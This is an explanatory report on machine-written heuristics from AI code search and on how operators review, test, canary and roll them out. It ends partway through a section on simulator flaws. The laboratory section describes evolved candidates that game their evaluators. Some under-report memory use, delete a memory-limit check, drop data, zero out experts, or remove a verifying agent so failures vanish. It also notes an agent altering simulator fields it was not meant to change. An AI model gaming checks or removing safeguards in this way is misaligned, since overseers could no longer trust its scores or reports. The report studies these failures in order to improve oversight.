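# Overseeing machine-written code that humans deploy into critical infrastructure

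## How AI search writes a heuristic and how it reaches a live system

Short pieces of code called heuristics control which machine in a large computer system runs a job, which item is dropped from a full cache, and how fast data is sent over a crowded link. Until recently, engineers wrote all of this code by hand, but some of it now comes from AI search. In AI search, a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) proposes programs, another program scores them, and the best ones become starting points for the next round. Engineers then install the winner. How much they should check the code beforehand and how closely they should watch it afterwards remain open questions.

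Checking matters most in critical infrastructure, the services that much else depends on, such as cloud platforms, power grids, telecommunications, aviation and payments. How much checking is enough depends on the consequences of failure. A bad rule for placing jobs in a data center leaves some machines idle, and an engineer can restore the old rule the same afternoon. But if the rule balances load on a power grid, a region may lose power before anyone has read the alert. The stakes also differ within a single cloud platform, since a fault that does little harm on ten machines can do a great deal on all of them at once.

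### Why live systems run on heuristics

A heuristic is a decision rule that gives good answers quickly but doesn't guarantee the best ones. Engineers use heuristics because they usually can't find the best answer in the time available. *Vulcan* (Dwivedula, Saxena et al., 2025) gives three reasons: there are too many possible actions, decisions come too often, and the system cannot observe some of the facts that matter. For example, a cache keeps copies of data in fast memory and must drop something when it fills up. The ideal choice is the item whose next use is furthest in the future, but nobody knows which item that is, so a common rule drops the one that has gone unused longest. Similarly, the number of orders in which a database could combine its tables to answer a query grows extremely fast with the number of tables, so the planning code estimates how much work different orders would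 take and skips most of the possibilities.

No such rule is best everywhere. Dwivedula and colleagues tested 17 caching rules on 106 recorded storage workloads, each from a different customer, and no rule performed best on even half of them. The best rules also changed with the size of the cache. A rule fitted to one workload can therefore beat a good general rule, but fitting it takes expert time. Complex systems such as the Linux kernel often run second-rate rules for years because experts lack that time, according to *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025). The group builds AI search tools, so it is not neutral about handwritten rules, but the caching result doesn't depend on its case for those tools.

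### A scheduler with two machines to choose from

A cluster scheduler is the program that assigns jobs to machines in a data center. Suppose a job arrives that needs 2 CPUs (processors) and 8 GB of memory, and two machines have room for it. Machine A has 8 CPUs and 8 GB free. Machine B has 5 CPUs and 20 GB free. If the job goes to A, A will have 6 CPUs left but no memory. Every job needs some memory, so nothing can use those 6 CPUs until a job on A finishes. Engineers call such CPUs stranded. If the job goes to B, B will have 3 CPUs and 12 GB left, enough for another job of the same size.

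The scheduler rules out the machines that cannot hold the job, uses a scoring function to score each of the others, and picks the one with the highest score. A plausible hand-written function is "tightest fit on memory", where the score is minus the number of gigabytes left over. Machine A gets 0 and machine B gets −12, so the job goes to A. This makes some sense because it keeps B's 20 GB whole for a job that needs a lot of memory, but the rule ignores CPUs.

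Whether the stranded CPUs matter depends on which jobs arrive next. If every later job were identical to this one, the two choices would be equally good, because the pair of machines could hold two more jobs either way. If the next job needs 6 CPUs and 4 GB, only machine A can take it, and only if the scheduler has kept A free. A scoring function is good or bad relative to a stream of jobs, so comparing functions requires running them on such a stream.

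### The search loop, step by step

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's version of the loop. An engineer starts with working code and puts markers around the only part the search may change. The code inside the markers is the seed program, which can be as crude as a function that returns a constant, so long as it runs. For the scheduler, the seed could be the tightest-memory function.

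Ordinary software then assembles a prompt for the language model. The prompt contains the current program, several earlier programs that did well, the scores for each, and instructions for proposing a change. Engineers can add background such as equations or research papers. The model returns an edit that specifies the exact lines to replace and their replacements. For the scheduler, the edit might add a penalty for machines whose leftover CPUs and memory are badly out of proportion. The software applies the edit to produce a new candidate.

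A program called the evaluator then scores each candidate. For a scheduler, the evaluator is a simulator, which Novikov and colleagues ran on historical snapshots of the jobs and machines in Google's data centers. A full evaluation can take on the order of 100 hours of computing, so engineers can use small, quick trials to remove broken candidates first. The evaluator defines what the search optimizes. If engineers forget to measure something, a candidate that makes it worse loses no points. A candidate may also score well through a flaw in the evaluator.

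The candidate and its scores go into the program database. AlphaEvolve draws the programs for the next prompt from this database, choosing mostly strong ones but keeping some variety, since a mediocre program may contain an idea that a later edit makes useful. PolicySmith, built by Dwivedula and colleagues, selects programs more simply. Each round produces 25 candidates, and the two best found so far become the examples in the next prompt. After 20 rounds, the search returns the highest scorer of the 500 candidates. One search for a caching rule used 5.5 hours of processor time, and eight searches together cost about $7 in model fees.

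Engineers can then move the winning heuristic into live software with very little work. *AgentServeSim* (2026) applied the loop to the code that decides how a server handles requests from AI agents, using a simulator as the evaluator and running 50 rounds for each kind of decision. The evolved code ran unchanged in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. Because nobody has to rewrite the code for the real system, engineers have one less occasion to read it.

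*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 recorded searches on mathematical and competitive-programming problems. The most common type of edit changed numerical constants. The winner was typically four edits from the seed in the programming tasks and six in the mathematical ones, and most of the other candidates were dead ends. Searches on systems code may behave differently, but if they don't, the edits that led to a winning rule are few enough for a person to read.

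### What an evolved rule changes

For Google's cluster manager, Borg, AlphaEvolve arrived at a scoring function of seven lines, which Google has since installed across its whole fleet. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free CPUs that the job would take, and *m* the share of its free memory. Then

score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and the two machines compare as follows.

| | Machine A | Machine B |
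|---|---|---|
| Free before the job | 8 CPUs, 8 GB | 5 CPUs, 20 GB |
| Free after the job | 6 CPUs, 0 GB | 3 CPUs, 12 GB |
| Share of free CPUs taken (*c*) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Share of free memory taken (*m*) | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Score under tightest fit on memory | 0 | −12 |
| Score under the evolved function | −5.5 | −2.8 |

The evolved function places the job on machine B. Most of the difference in score comes from the two ratios, whose sum is 2 when *c* equals *m* and rises as the shares move apart. The shares are equal on machine B, so the sum is 2 and the free resources stay at one CPU per 4 GB after the job is placed. On machine A the sum is 4.25. The plain terms *c* and *m* favor machines on which the job would use little of the free CPU and memory.

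A reader can learn a lot from the function's seven lines. It ranks only machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so a poor score wastes capacity but cannot send a job to a machine too small for it. The function does not favor placing a job where it would even out a lopsided machine, because the ratios are lowest when the proportions stay the same. That could be an oversight, or it could suit Google's mix of jobs, and a reader cannot tell which from the formula alone. A careful reader would also notice that if a job requests no memory, *m* is zero and the last term divides by zero. Whether such a job can reach the function depends on code elsewhere in the scheduler.

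### From the winner to the whole fleet

In *Vulcan*, Dwivedula and colleagues set three requirements for a generated heuristic. It must perform at least as well as the rule it replaces. It must have execution safety, which means it runs without crashes, memory errors, leaks or endless loops. It must also follow the surrounding system's rules, for instance by reporting its own memory use correctly. The evaluator's score measures performance, so engineers rely largely on checks after the search for the other two requirements.

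Checking usually starts with human review, in which an engineer other than the author reads the change and approves it, questions it or sends it back. When AI search writes the code, the reviewer may be the first person to read it. Tests run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with what engineers expect. Tests for the scheduler would include awkward cases, such as the job that asks for no memory.

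Tests miss some defects because a test environment never quite matches the live one and no set of tests covers every situation. Engineers therefore try the change on a small part of the live system, called the canary. Google's *Canarying Releases* calls the rest the control. If the canary does noticeably worse than the control, the engineers stop the release and roll it back. A defect that makes 20% of requests fail when released everywhere would fail only 1% of all requests when released to a canary that handles 5% of traffic. For the scheduler, a natural canary is one cluster among many.

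If the canary does well, a staged rollout extends the change to a growing share of machines, with a check at each step. Microsoft's *Advancing safe deployment practices* describes this process for Azure, the company's cloud platform. A change moves from test environments to canary regions, which are complete data-center regions with a small set of invited customers, then to a pilot phase on more varied hardware, and then to one region after another. Between stages, the change must run for a set period called the bake time. Office workers log on in the morning and gamers in the evening, so an hour-long run would test the change under only one of those loads. Central policy sets the bake times, and developers cannot shorten them.

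Engineers roll out changes slowly to limit the blast radius, the amount of the system one bad change can damage before someone or something stops it. *OPS06-BP03 Employ safe deployment strategies*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lists releasing a faulty change to all of production at once as a common mistake. Amazon also avoids changing more than one availability zone (an isolated group of data centers) in a region at the same time, according to AWS's *Implement change*.

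Throughout the rollout, monitoring software tracks errors, delays and, for a scheduler, the number of waiting jobs and the amount of stranded capacity. Microsoft's *Recommendations for safe deployment practices* recommends halting the rollout immediately when an alert points to harm to users, and continuing only if every indicator stays healthy through the bake time. The usual remedy for a problem is rollback, which returns the live system to its earlier version or setting. Rollback is quicker with a feature flag, a switch that turns a piece of code on or off without a new release, because the old scoring function can sit beside the new one, ready for use. Rollback restores the old rule but not the earlier state of the machines, because jobs that the new function has already placed stay where they are until they finish or the scheduler moves them.

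### Selected code, installed code and acting agents

Engineers put hand-written code through the same stages, but code from AI search needs separate thought, partly because of how it is produced. A human author normally has a reason for each line and can explain it when a reviewer asks. In AI search, a candidate survives because of its score. The language model may attach an explanation to an edit, but selection does not depend on whether the explanation is true. PolicySmith's best caching rule multiplies an item's use count by 20, subtracts its age divided by 300 and its size divided by 500, and subtracts another 40 if the item is missing from a list of recent removals. The only known reason for using 300 rather than 200 is that the whole formula did well on one recorded workload. Human programmers also leave unexplained constants in their code, but a reviewer can usually find the programmer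 and ask about them.

The code is also easy to replace. Dwivedula and colleagues propose running a new search whenever the workload or hardware changes, with the programmer supervising the process instead of writing the logic. But the replacement will be a different program. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 points at which a search had found a new best program and gave a model the same prompt ten more times for each. The new programs nearly always ran but almost never matched the original program's text, and they typically recovered about three quarters of its score. A reviewer who has approved one version therefore knows little about its replacement, even if both came from the same prompt.

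In *AI in SRE*, which covers reliability engineering at Google, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues expect AI to multiply the amount of new code by four to ten. At that volume, they think line-by-line review will turn into rubber-stamping. They also expect rollback to become riskier, because returning to an older version discards every repair made since. These forecasts are about AI-written code in general. A single seven-line function doesn't create these problems, but a separate rule for every customer's workload might.

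In other respects, an evolved heuristic is easy to oversee because it is plain, fixed code that people can read, test and decline to install. Novikov and colleagues preferred it to a neural network trained by trial and error partly because engineers could interpret it, debug it and predict what it would do.

Google's AI Operator, which Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe, is an AI agent that acts on a live system. It investigates alerts, works out a likely cause and selects a repair. A person must approve the repair for critical operations, while the agent carries it out alone for minor incidents. Because the agent composes each action as it runs, nobody can review its actions before it is deployed, so Google uses controls that apply when it acts: narrow permissions, compulsory dry runs, and an emergency button that pauses every agent at once. A language model that writes a scoring function,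 by contrast, finishes its work before the code goes live, and the function stays as the reviewer read it until somebody replaces it.

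## Machine-written heuristics already in production

The seven-line scoring function that Google installed in Borg had been running for more than a year by May 2025, according to Google DeepMind (2025). Google has since used AlphaEvolve on its database and its chips, and the tool has been available to all Google Cloud customers since July 2026. Meta uses a similar search to write low-level code for its advertising models. The engineers behind these projects have published very different amounts about how they checked the code, from a public review in one case to two sentences in another.

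### Rules that mostly risk waste

AlphaEvolve started from the function Borg already used. Novikov and colleagues used a simulator to select the best new function on historical workloads, then tested it on a separate set of recent ones. Without that second test, a function could be selected for fitting peculiarities of the old data. The new function beat the production function on the recent workloads too, and Google deployed it across its whole fleet. It recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, capacity that would otherwise be stranded.

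Novikov and colleagues report that measurements after the release confirmed the simulator's results. This matters more for oversight than the 0.7% does, because it suggests that the simulation gap was small for this rule. But they don't give the simulator's prediction alongside the live figure, so a reader cannot tell how close the two were. They also don't explain how they separated the function's effect from other changes in the fleet. An average can also hide bad days. Losing every machine for an hour would remove about 0.01% of a year's computing, which is too little to notice in a figure of 0.7%.

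Google chose code over deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error, partly because the code is readable. An engineer puzzled by one placement can work out the seven-line function's scores on paper. A network would also score each machine, but the engineer couldn't follow how it calculated the scores. The evolved code also performed better, so the case doesn't show what an operator would do if the network performed several percent better.

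A bad score in Borg mainly wastes capacity, and the heuristic AlphaEvolve wrote for training Gemini, Google's family of language models, carries a similarly limited risk. To multiply large matrices, a chip splits them into blocks. The heuristic chooses only the size of the blocks, so a bad choice slows the multiplication without making the result wrong. Novikov and colleagues scored candidates on real chips rather than in a simulator, using half of the matrix shapes they had collected from users and keeping the other half for testing. The new heuristic, which Google uses in production, made the operation 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

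Spanner, Google's distributed database, is a less certain case. It stores data in sorted files and merges them in the background, which is called compaction. Each merge rewrites old data, so Spanner writes more to storage than its users asked it to. The ratio between the two amounts is called write amplification. In a May 2026 update, Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve had refined the compaction heuristics and reduced write amplification by 20%. They did not give the workload, the length of the measurement, the date of any release or any figure for reads. Merging less often is an easy way to reduce writes, but it can leave more files to search for each query, so the 20% alone does not show that the database improved overall.

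### Code that can produce wrong answers

Chip design needs stricter checks because engineers can't roll back a circuit once it has been manufactured. AlphaEvolve found a way to remove unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's TPU, a chip for AI workloads. Google required verification that any proposed change preserved the circuit's function, and the TPU's designers confirmed that this one did. Google's ordinary design software later found the same saving independently, which is reassuring about correctness but also means the chip would have had the saving without AlphaEvolve.

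The 2026 update quotes Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, on a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of TPUs. The update doesn't mention how the circuit was verified. If a design surprises experienced engineers, their intuition is a poor check on it, so they depend more on formal verification.

The search also edited code that a compiler had generated for attention, the central operation in a language model. Software compared each candidate with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. That is a much stronger check than any Novikov and colleagues report for their other software. The attention operation itself ran 32% faster, but they do not report putting the new version into service.

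The most open review was of code from AlphaDev, an earlier DeepMind system that used reinforcement learning instead of a language model. AlphaDev treated writing a sorting routine as a single-player game (Mankowitz et al., 2023). Its routines for very short lists went into the standard C++ library of LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler project. These routines are exact algorithms rather than heuristics, so each output is either right or wrong.

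Gelmi (2022) proposed the change in *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*, posted to a public mailing list on January 24, 2022. Gelmi said that reinforcement learning had generated the code, reported that it sorted random integers faster on Intel, AMD and ARM machines, and asked three people to review it. Klauser (2022) recorded its acceptance on April 8, 74 days later. The accepted version changed both the library's sorting code and its tests, and LLVM's record of the change names the reviewers.

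The code the reviewers had to test was unusually easy to check, because five numbers can be arranged in only 541 different orders, counting ties, and a test can try them all. A test can't try every combination of jobs that might reach a scheduler.

Maintainers have also been able to keep working on the code. In August 2024, LLVM's *Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit* removed some duplicate functions and changed how the library chooses between AlphaDev's kind of routine and the ordinary kind. It tidied the code and did not correct a wrong result. Anyone can check the file's public history to see whether other changes were corrections, which outsiders cannot do for Borg.

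Meta's KernelEvolve system produces much more code. It writes kernels, small programs that each carry out one step of an AI model on a particular chip. *KernelEvolve* (2026), a post on Meta's engineering blog, reports that the kernels raised the throughput of one advertising model by more than 60% on NVIDIA chips and sped up the training of another by more than 25% on Meta's own chips.

A candidate kernel scores zero if its outputs don't match those of reference code, and otherwise its score is its speedup. The blog post describes the match as "bitwise accuracy", which would mean that the outputs are identical. The research paper, *KernelEvolve* (2025), describes a looser test. For one kernel, an output could differ from the reference value *r* by up to

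0.0001 + 0.0005 × |*r*|

so an output of 1.0005 would pass where the reference gave 1. Some tolerance is sensible, since chips round differently when they add numbers in a different order. But it means that the paper's 100% correctness, over 480 combinations of operation and chip, holds for the chosen tolerances and inputs. Each generated file also contains the reference code and the function that produces the test inputs, along with the new kernel. If the language model misread the specification, the same mistake could enter both the kernel and the reference, and the comparison would miss it.

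The kernels are also specialized. On a production input, one ran 2.3 times as fast as the standard routine. On a randomly chosen input with eight times as many channels, it ran at 0.63 times the standard speed. Meta therefore keeps the chip makers' libraries as a fallback for inputs on which a generated kernel is slower. This fallback protects against slow kernels but would not catch a fast kernel that gives wrong results.

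Meta has published little about who approves a kernel. The KernelEvolve paper lists automatic deployment as future work, which implies that people or separate release software still decide what goes live, but it doesn't cover human review, rollout stages or failures after release. KernelEvolve is part of a larger system for developing advertising models. Meta's *Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)* (2026) mentions human oversight of that system at "key strategic decision points", which could mean approving a project without reading any of its kernels.

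### Results from outside live systems

Some of the most striking figures come from outside live systems. In their 2026 update, Novikov and colleagues include work on optimal power flow, the problem of choosing generator settings that meet demand cheaply without overloading the grid. They had trained a neural network to propose solutions, and on a set of these problems AlphaEvolve raised the share of feasible solutions, those that respect the grid's limits, from 14% to more than 88%. They name no grid operator that uses the network, and nearly 12% of its answers may still break a limit, so other software would have to repair them. They also report better rules for dropping items from a cache, found in two days rather than months, but do not say whether any live cache uses them.

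The customers' results are similarly mixed. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, collected statements from more than a dozen organizations. FM Logistic, which runs warehouses, reports routes that are 10.4% more efficient and save over 15,000 km of staff travel, apparently in a live deployment. Kinaxis, which sells planning software, reports a gain of more than 22% in forecast accuracy, but from early tests on benchmark datasets. The chip maker Infineon describes only "initial experiments". Klarna, a payments company, doubled the speed of one of its largest training pipelines after the search tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. Payments are critical infrastructure, but this change was to model training rather than to payment processing.

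These customers disclose almost nothing about their release process. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius describe four steps, from defining the problem to deploying the winner "directly into your production workloads", and do not include human review among them. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, is the exception among the customers and says its engineers still own "the benchmark, review, and release decision". Klarna's engineers praised rewrites that "no engineer would have tried", but did not explain how they checked that the rewrites were sound.

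### A system that replaces its own rules

In all these cases, somebody could have read the code before it went live. Jiang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOPOIESIS*, built a system with no human release step to manage a cluster of machines that run language models. One function determines when to reorganize the cluster and another determines how, for example by moving a model to different chips. While the cluster serves requests, a separate process takes a recording of recent traffic, searches for better versions of both functions, and scores them by replaying the recording in a simulator. When it finds a better pair, it writes the code to a shared area. The live system loads the code at its next check, which can be seconds later, and uses it immediately.

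People still choose the starting functions, the simulator and the time limits. After that, the safeguards are automatic. The system abandons candidates that run too long and discards those that crash or score badly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a language model can write code that runs but does the wrong thing, and they rely on the simulator to catch such code. They don't describe a canary deployment or an automatic return to the previous functions if live performance drops.

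The simulator scores a rule by the time needed to finish all the recorded work, so a rule that finishes sooner overall is not penalized for keeping a few users waiting far too long. Jiang and colleagues note that engineers could score slow requests instead, but they would have to know beforehand to measure them. In one experiment, the search added a requirement that every model keep at least one active group of chips. This is a sensible safety rule, but a later rewrite could remove it because it is part of the evolved code.

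Adding a reviewer would be technically simple, because new code already sits in the shared area before the live system loads it. But requiring a person to approve each version would remove much of the benefit of adapting quickly. A search took less than ten minutes in the reported tests, so a cluster could in principle receive more than a hundred new versions a day.

Autopoiesis is not evidence that this arrangement is safe in production. Jiang and colleagues tested it on clusters of up to 64 chips with recorded and partly artificial traffic. It improved performance by 34% on average over three existing systems, but they did not measure how often a swap goes wrong.

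### What operators disclose

The table shows what the operators, or the researchers for Autopoiesis, have published about each stage. A dash means their accounts of the case don't cover that stage.

| Case | Human review | Tests before release | Rollout stages | Fallback | Later failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borg scheduling | – | Simulator, then unseen workloads | – | – | – |
| Spanner compaction | – | – | – | – | – |
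| TPU circuit (2025) | By the chip's designers | Functional verification | – | – | – |
| Sorting routines in LLVM | Public, by named reviewers | Public tests and benchmarks | Users choose when to upgrade | Ordinary routines remain for other data types | Public change history |
| Meta's kernels | – | Comparison with reference code | – | Chip makers' libraries, for slow cases | – |
| AlphaEvolve customers | JetBrains only | Mostly scores on each customer's own measure | – | – | – |
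| Autopoiesis (research only) | None | Replay in a simulator | None, immediate swap | – | – |

An operator may have carried out a stage that is marked with a dash. Google, for example, recommends canaries to others and very probably released the Borg function in steps, but an outsider cannot learn how many steps there were, how long each lasted or what result would have stopped the release. Another operator would need those details to copy the practice. The operators describe testing most fully, perhaps because test scores also show how good the new code is.

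Almost all of this evidence comes from organizations describing their own work, often to promote a product. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* notes that every performance figure in the July announcement comes from Google or its customers, with no independent benchmarks. It also warns that a customer's gain on its own evaluator may come from a gap in what the evaluator measures.

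Companies also have little reason to report that they have withdrawn a heuristic. If an engineer installs an evolved caching rule, sees slow responses on the second day and restores the old rule, the episode will probably be recorded only in an internal note. The column for later failures could therefore be empty because failures are rare, or because they are fairly common but easy to reverse. Nobody has published how many evolved heuristics operators have installed, so even a complete list of failures would not give a failure rate.

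There is also no comparison group. To judge whether evolved code needs more oversight than handwritten code, one would want to compare both kinds of change to the same system, released through the same stages, and count how many of each caused problems. Engineers changed Borg's scheduler by hand for years before AlphaEvolve existed, so Google probably has such records, but it has not published them.

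## Experiments on what goes wrong in machine-written heuristics

Operators have published almost nothing about evolved heuristics that failed, so most of the evidence about their faults comes from laboratories. Researchers there can read every candidate program, including those a company would throw away, and compare its score with what its code does.

### Caches that held more than their limit

In *Vulcan*, Dwivedula and colleagues had Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 write rules for dropping items from a cache. They scored the rules on ten recorded workloads in the libCacheSim simulator and compared them with FIFO (first in, first out), which drops the item that entered the cache earliest.

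In one experiment, a 50-round evolutionary search, the model could write the whole rule, including the metadata the rule keeps about each item, such as a count of past requests. Metadata takes up memory too, so every rule must declare how many bytes of it are used per item. Several rules, including the best one, declared 16 bytes but used up to 40.

The wrong figure raised the hit rate, the share of requests the cache can answer, without improving the choice of items. libCacheSim uses the declared figure to check whether there is room before it admits an item. Suppose the cache has 1,160,000 bytes and every item is 100 bytes long. With 16 bytes of declared metadata, an item seems to need 116 bytes, so the simulator admits 10,000 items. With their actual 40 bytes of metadata, they need 140 bytes each, or 1,400,000 bytes in total, which is 21% more than the cache has. A rule that declared all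 40 bytes could keep only 8,285 items and would miss more requests. The distortion shrinks as items get larger, and at 4,096 bytes per item the overrun would be only 0.6%. On a live server, a cache that uses more than its share of memory can slow or crash other programs on the same machine.

In the main text of *Vulcan*, Dwivedula and colleagues report that after they corrected the code by hand, the best rule improved on FIFO by 1.2% to 13.66%, about as much as several handwritten rules. According to the appendix, all fifty rules under-reported their metadata, and the uncorrected gain was 3% to 5.1%. The two accounts aren't consistent enough to show how much of the original score was false.

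The likely cause also depends on how many rules gave the wrong figure. If only some did, the search would have tended to keep them because they scored higher. If all fifty did, the language model was making the same mistake every time, and the search had no correct rule to select. Either way, the evaluator could not detect the error, because it accepted the declared figure without checking it.

Dwivedula and colleagues then gave the task to Claude Code, an AI agent that can search a codebase, run commands and test its work. The best of its ten rules beat FIFO by 0.2% to 23%, and none exploited the metadata figure. But four of the ten changed internal values that libCacheSim lets rules read but not change. In the appendix's example, several rules stored the current time in a field that belongs to the simulator. This does no harm until another part of the program reads the field and gets the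 wrong value.

One of the ten rules also had a double-free bug, which means it returned the same piece of memory to the system twice. This can crash a program or corrupt its data. In libCacheSim, an item can be removed either because the rule selects it or because the caller deletes it by name. The tests used only the first method, so they never triggered the bug, but a live cache may use the second whenever an item goes out of date. Engineers call a fault that does no harm until particular conditions trigger it a latent defect. According to the appendix, this one was in the second-best rule, so an engineer choosing by score could easily have installed it.

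Ten rules are too few to give a reliable fault rate. One double-free bug in ten rules is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The four rules that changed internal values may not contain four separate mistakes. The main text describes ten independent runs, but the appendix describes a search in which earlier rules served as examples for later ones, so one mistake could have been copied from rule to rule.

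The last experiment gave the model much less freedom. An ordinary rule picked eight items that the cache might drop, and the evolved function only chose among them. The function could not access the simulator's internal values, and none of the evolved functions had an execution-safety fault, but nearly all of the gain disappeared. When the ordinary rule was LRU, which drops the item that has gone unused longest, the best evolved version beat FIFO by 0.05% to 7.76%, while LRU alone beat it by 0.04% to 7.53%. When FIFO picked the eight items, the gain was at most 0.19%. Dwivedula and colleagues built Vulcan's restricted language and interfaces to avoid this trade-off, so the failure of both extremes supports their case for it. However, they tried only one narrow design, and another might have kept more of the gain.

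### High scores for the wrong reasons

A group at UC Berkeley has used AI search on a wider range of problems. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a language model sort the failures in 420 recorded traces. About a third of the failures were programs that did not compile, did not fit the evaluator or ran out of time or memory. In roughly half, the search got stuck or wandered. Both kinds waste money but are easy to notice. The remaining sixth or so were programs that ran normally but ignored a constraint, made only shallow changes, worked well only on the test workloads or exploited a gap in the scoring.

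The sequel, *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), gives several examples of candidates that exploited how they were scored. In one, the researchers were searching for a way to spread work over the chips that run a mixture-of-experts model, which is built from many smaller networks called experts. A candidate balanced the load very evenly by giving 97% of the experts a weight of zero. The researchers prevented this by requiring at least one working copy of every expert.

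In another search, for cheap routes for copying data to several cloud regions, one candidate cut the cost by 90% by leaving out some of the data. In a third, for ways to place AI models on chips with limited memory, a candidate deleted the variable that held the memory limit. The new code caught and ignored the resulting error, so the limit no longer applied. In both cases, the search could rewrite the whole file. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend starting with edits to marked sections only, with limits and checks kept outside them.

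A score can also reward the removal of a safeguard. One search tried to improve a team of AI agents that write software, using a score that fell with each failure another program found in the team's work, including failures of verification. The last version had no verifying agent, so verification could no longer fail. Judged by the score alone, this change would have looked like progress, but the team's success rate on programming tasks, which the search did not optimize, fell from 53% to 30%, below the original team's 40%.

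Sometimes the score leaves out an ordinary concern such as running time. In the main caching experiments in *Vulcan*, the score counted missed requests, and only a limit of 100 seconds per test kept the rules from being too slow. On average, the evolved rules took 13.4 times as long to run as FIFO. One of the strongest existing rules was about as slow, so the extra time may be acceptable in exchange for fewer misses, but an engineer who looked only at the score would not know about it.

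*Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng et al.) argues that systems problems suit AI search because correctness is easy to check. For example, a program can confirm that a load balancer has scheduled every task. The failures the paper reports support this only in part, because people can forget to include even an easy check. The rule that every region must receive all the data is simple to test, but the evaluator didn't test it until a candidate had broken it.

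How the evaluator uses a correctness check also matters. In a search for a faster caching algorithm on graphics chips, the score balanced correctness against speed. After 120 rounds, the final program was faster than the original but still failed some edge-case tests. Cheng and colleagues advise giving broken programs low scores instead of discarding them, because they may contain good ideas. In one search, a candidate exceeded a 600-second limit, but a repair cut its running time to 2.6 seconds and it became the best program of the run. This supports keeping broken programs during a search, but the program that engineers install should pass every correctness test.

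In a search for rules that control how fast computers send data over a network, GPT-5 wrote C++ code that used data after deleting it and followed invalid pointers. Gemini 3's code had neither of these memory bugs. Cheng and colleagues attribute the bugs to the greater length and complexity of GPT-5's programs, which averaged 461 lines over ten problems, compared with 289 for Gemini 3's. But on the network problem itself, the averages were 415 and 387 lines, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

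### Overfitting and tests in stages

A program overfits when it does well on the recordings used in the search but badly on new ones. The Berkeley group studied this with spot instances, cloud machines that are cheap because the provider can take them back at any moment. A scheduler must decide when to use spot instances and when to pay full price so that a job still meets its deadline. Both papers report that a rule evolved on a single pattern of availability did worse on new patterns.

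Their evidence for this is weak. Their appendices compare a search that used 3% of the training data with one that used all of it. According to the sequel, the savings curves have similar shapes in both cases, and the three scheduling methods rank in the same order. In another experiment on the same problem, a search given only the average cost reduced it by 7.7%. Adding details of the five worst cases raised the reduction to 13.0%, but a full breakdown of every case lowered it to 10.2%. Cheng and colleagues attribute that drop to overfitting, though a very long prompt could also have distracted the model from the main problem.

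Even so, it is sensible to use varied workloads, keep some recordings out of the search, and penalize long programs, which have more room for special cases. Google kept some recordings out of the search for its Borg scheduling function.

Both papers also recommend testing in stages, starting with quick, rough tests and moving to more accurate ones. A rough formula removes the worst candidates, increasingly detailed simulators test the rest, and the survivors run on an emulator (hardware or software that closely imitates the real machine) and finally on the real system. The group has not shown how well the full sequence works. One of its early experiments checked a program's syntax before running a full simulation, but the settings published with the sequel turn off staged evaluation in OpenEvolve, one of the group's search tools. Because the early tests screen the most candidates, an error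 in the rough formula can discard the best program before it reaches an accurate test.

Cheng and colleagues note that how much detail a simulator needs depends on which solutions the search may try. A network simulator that ignores collisions between large transfers may be accurate enough to compare existing designs that rarely cause such collisions. If a search then proposes a design that sends many large transfers at once, the omission could determine which design scores best.

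### When a simulator's flaw changes the winner

Every simulator leaves something out, but many omissions don't change which design ranks first. For example, if a simulator underestimates every design's delay by the same amount, the best design still comes first. *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can tell when a flaw matters. Each problem concerns servers that run language models and asks which of four designs would be fastest. The model being tested can read the designs, the workload, a description of the system, and the simulator's code and predictions. The simulator contains one deliberate flaw, and a copy without the flaw supplies the correct answer.

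For example, after a chip processes a user's prompt, it can generate the answer itself or hand the work to another chip, which requires a large data transfer. In the system described, each chip has one network connection, so simultaneous transfers must share it. The flawed simulator gives every pair of chips its own link, which makes some transfers look too fast. The table shows the time within which 95% of requests finish. The other two designs were slower in every case.

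| Design | Smaller transfers, flawed simulator | Smaller transfers, sound simulator | Larger transfers, flawed simulator | Larger transfers, sound simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over to the least busy chip | 2.83 s | 3.03 s | 1.65 s | 2.06 s |
| Stay on the same chip | 3.47 s | 3.47 s | 1.82 s | 1.82 s |

The flawed simulator recommends handing over in both workloads. With smaller transfers, the recommendation is still right, so the problem is "upheld". With larger transfers, staying on the same chip is faster, so the problem is "overturned". The two problems are paired because they have the same designs, flaw and recommendation. Someone who always follows the simulator will get exactly one right, and someone who rejects every flawed simulator will get at most one right. Solving both requires working out how the flaw affects each workload.

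Hwang and colleagues built 29 such pairs, or 58 problems, from seven flaws. Besides the network flaw, these included a limit on how much earlier work a server could reuse, a cost based on the largest request instead of the sum of all requests, and a formula with a missing term. If *U* is the percentage of upheld problems a model gets right and *O* the percentage of overturned ones, the two measures are

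judgment = (*U* + *O*) / 2

disposition = (*U* − *O*) / 2

Judgment is overall accuracy. Disposition is positive if a model does better when the simulator is right and negative if it does better when the simulator is wrong. A model that always follows the simulator gets a judgment of 50 and a disposition of +50.

Thirteen GPT, Grok and Gemini models attempted each problem three times and could review their choice before finalizing it. The table gives their final scores. The last column shows how often their answers correctly identified the flaw when the simulator was flawed.

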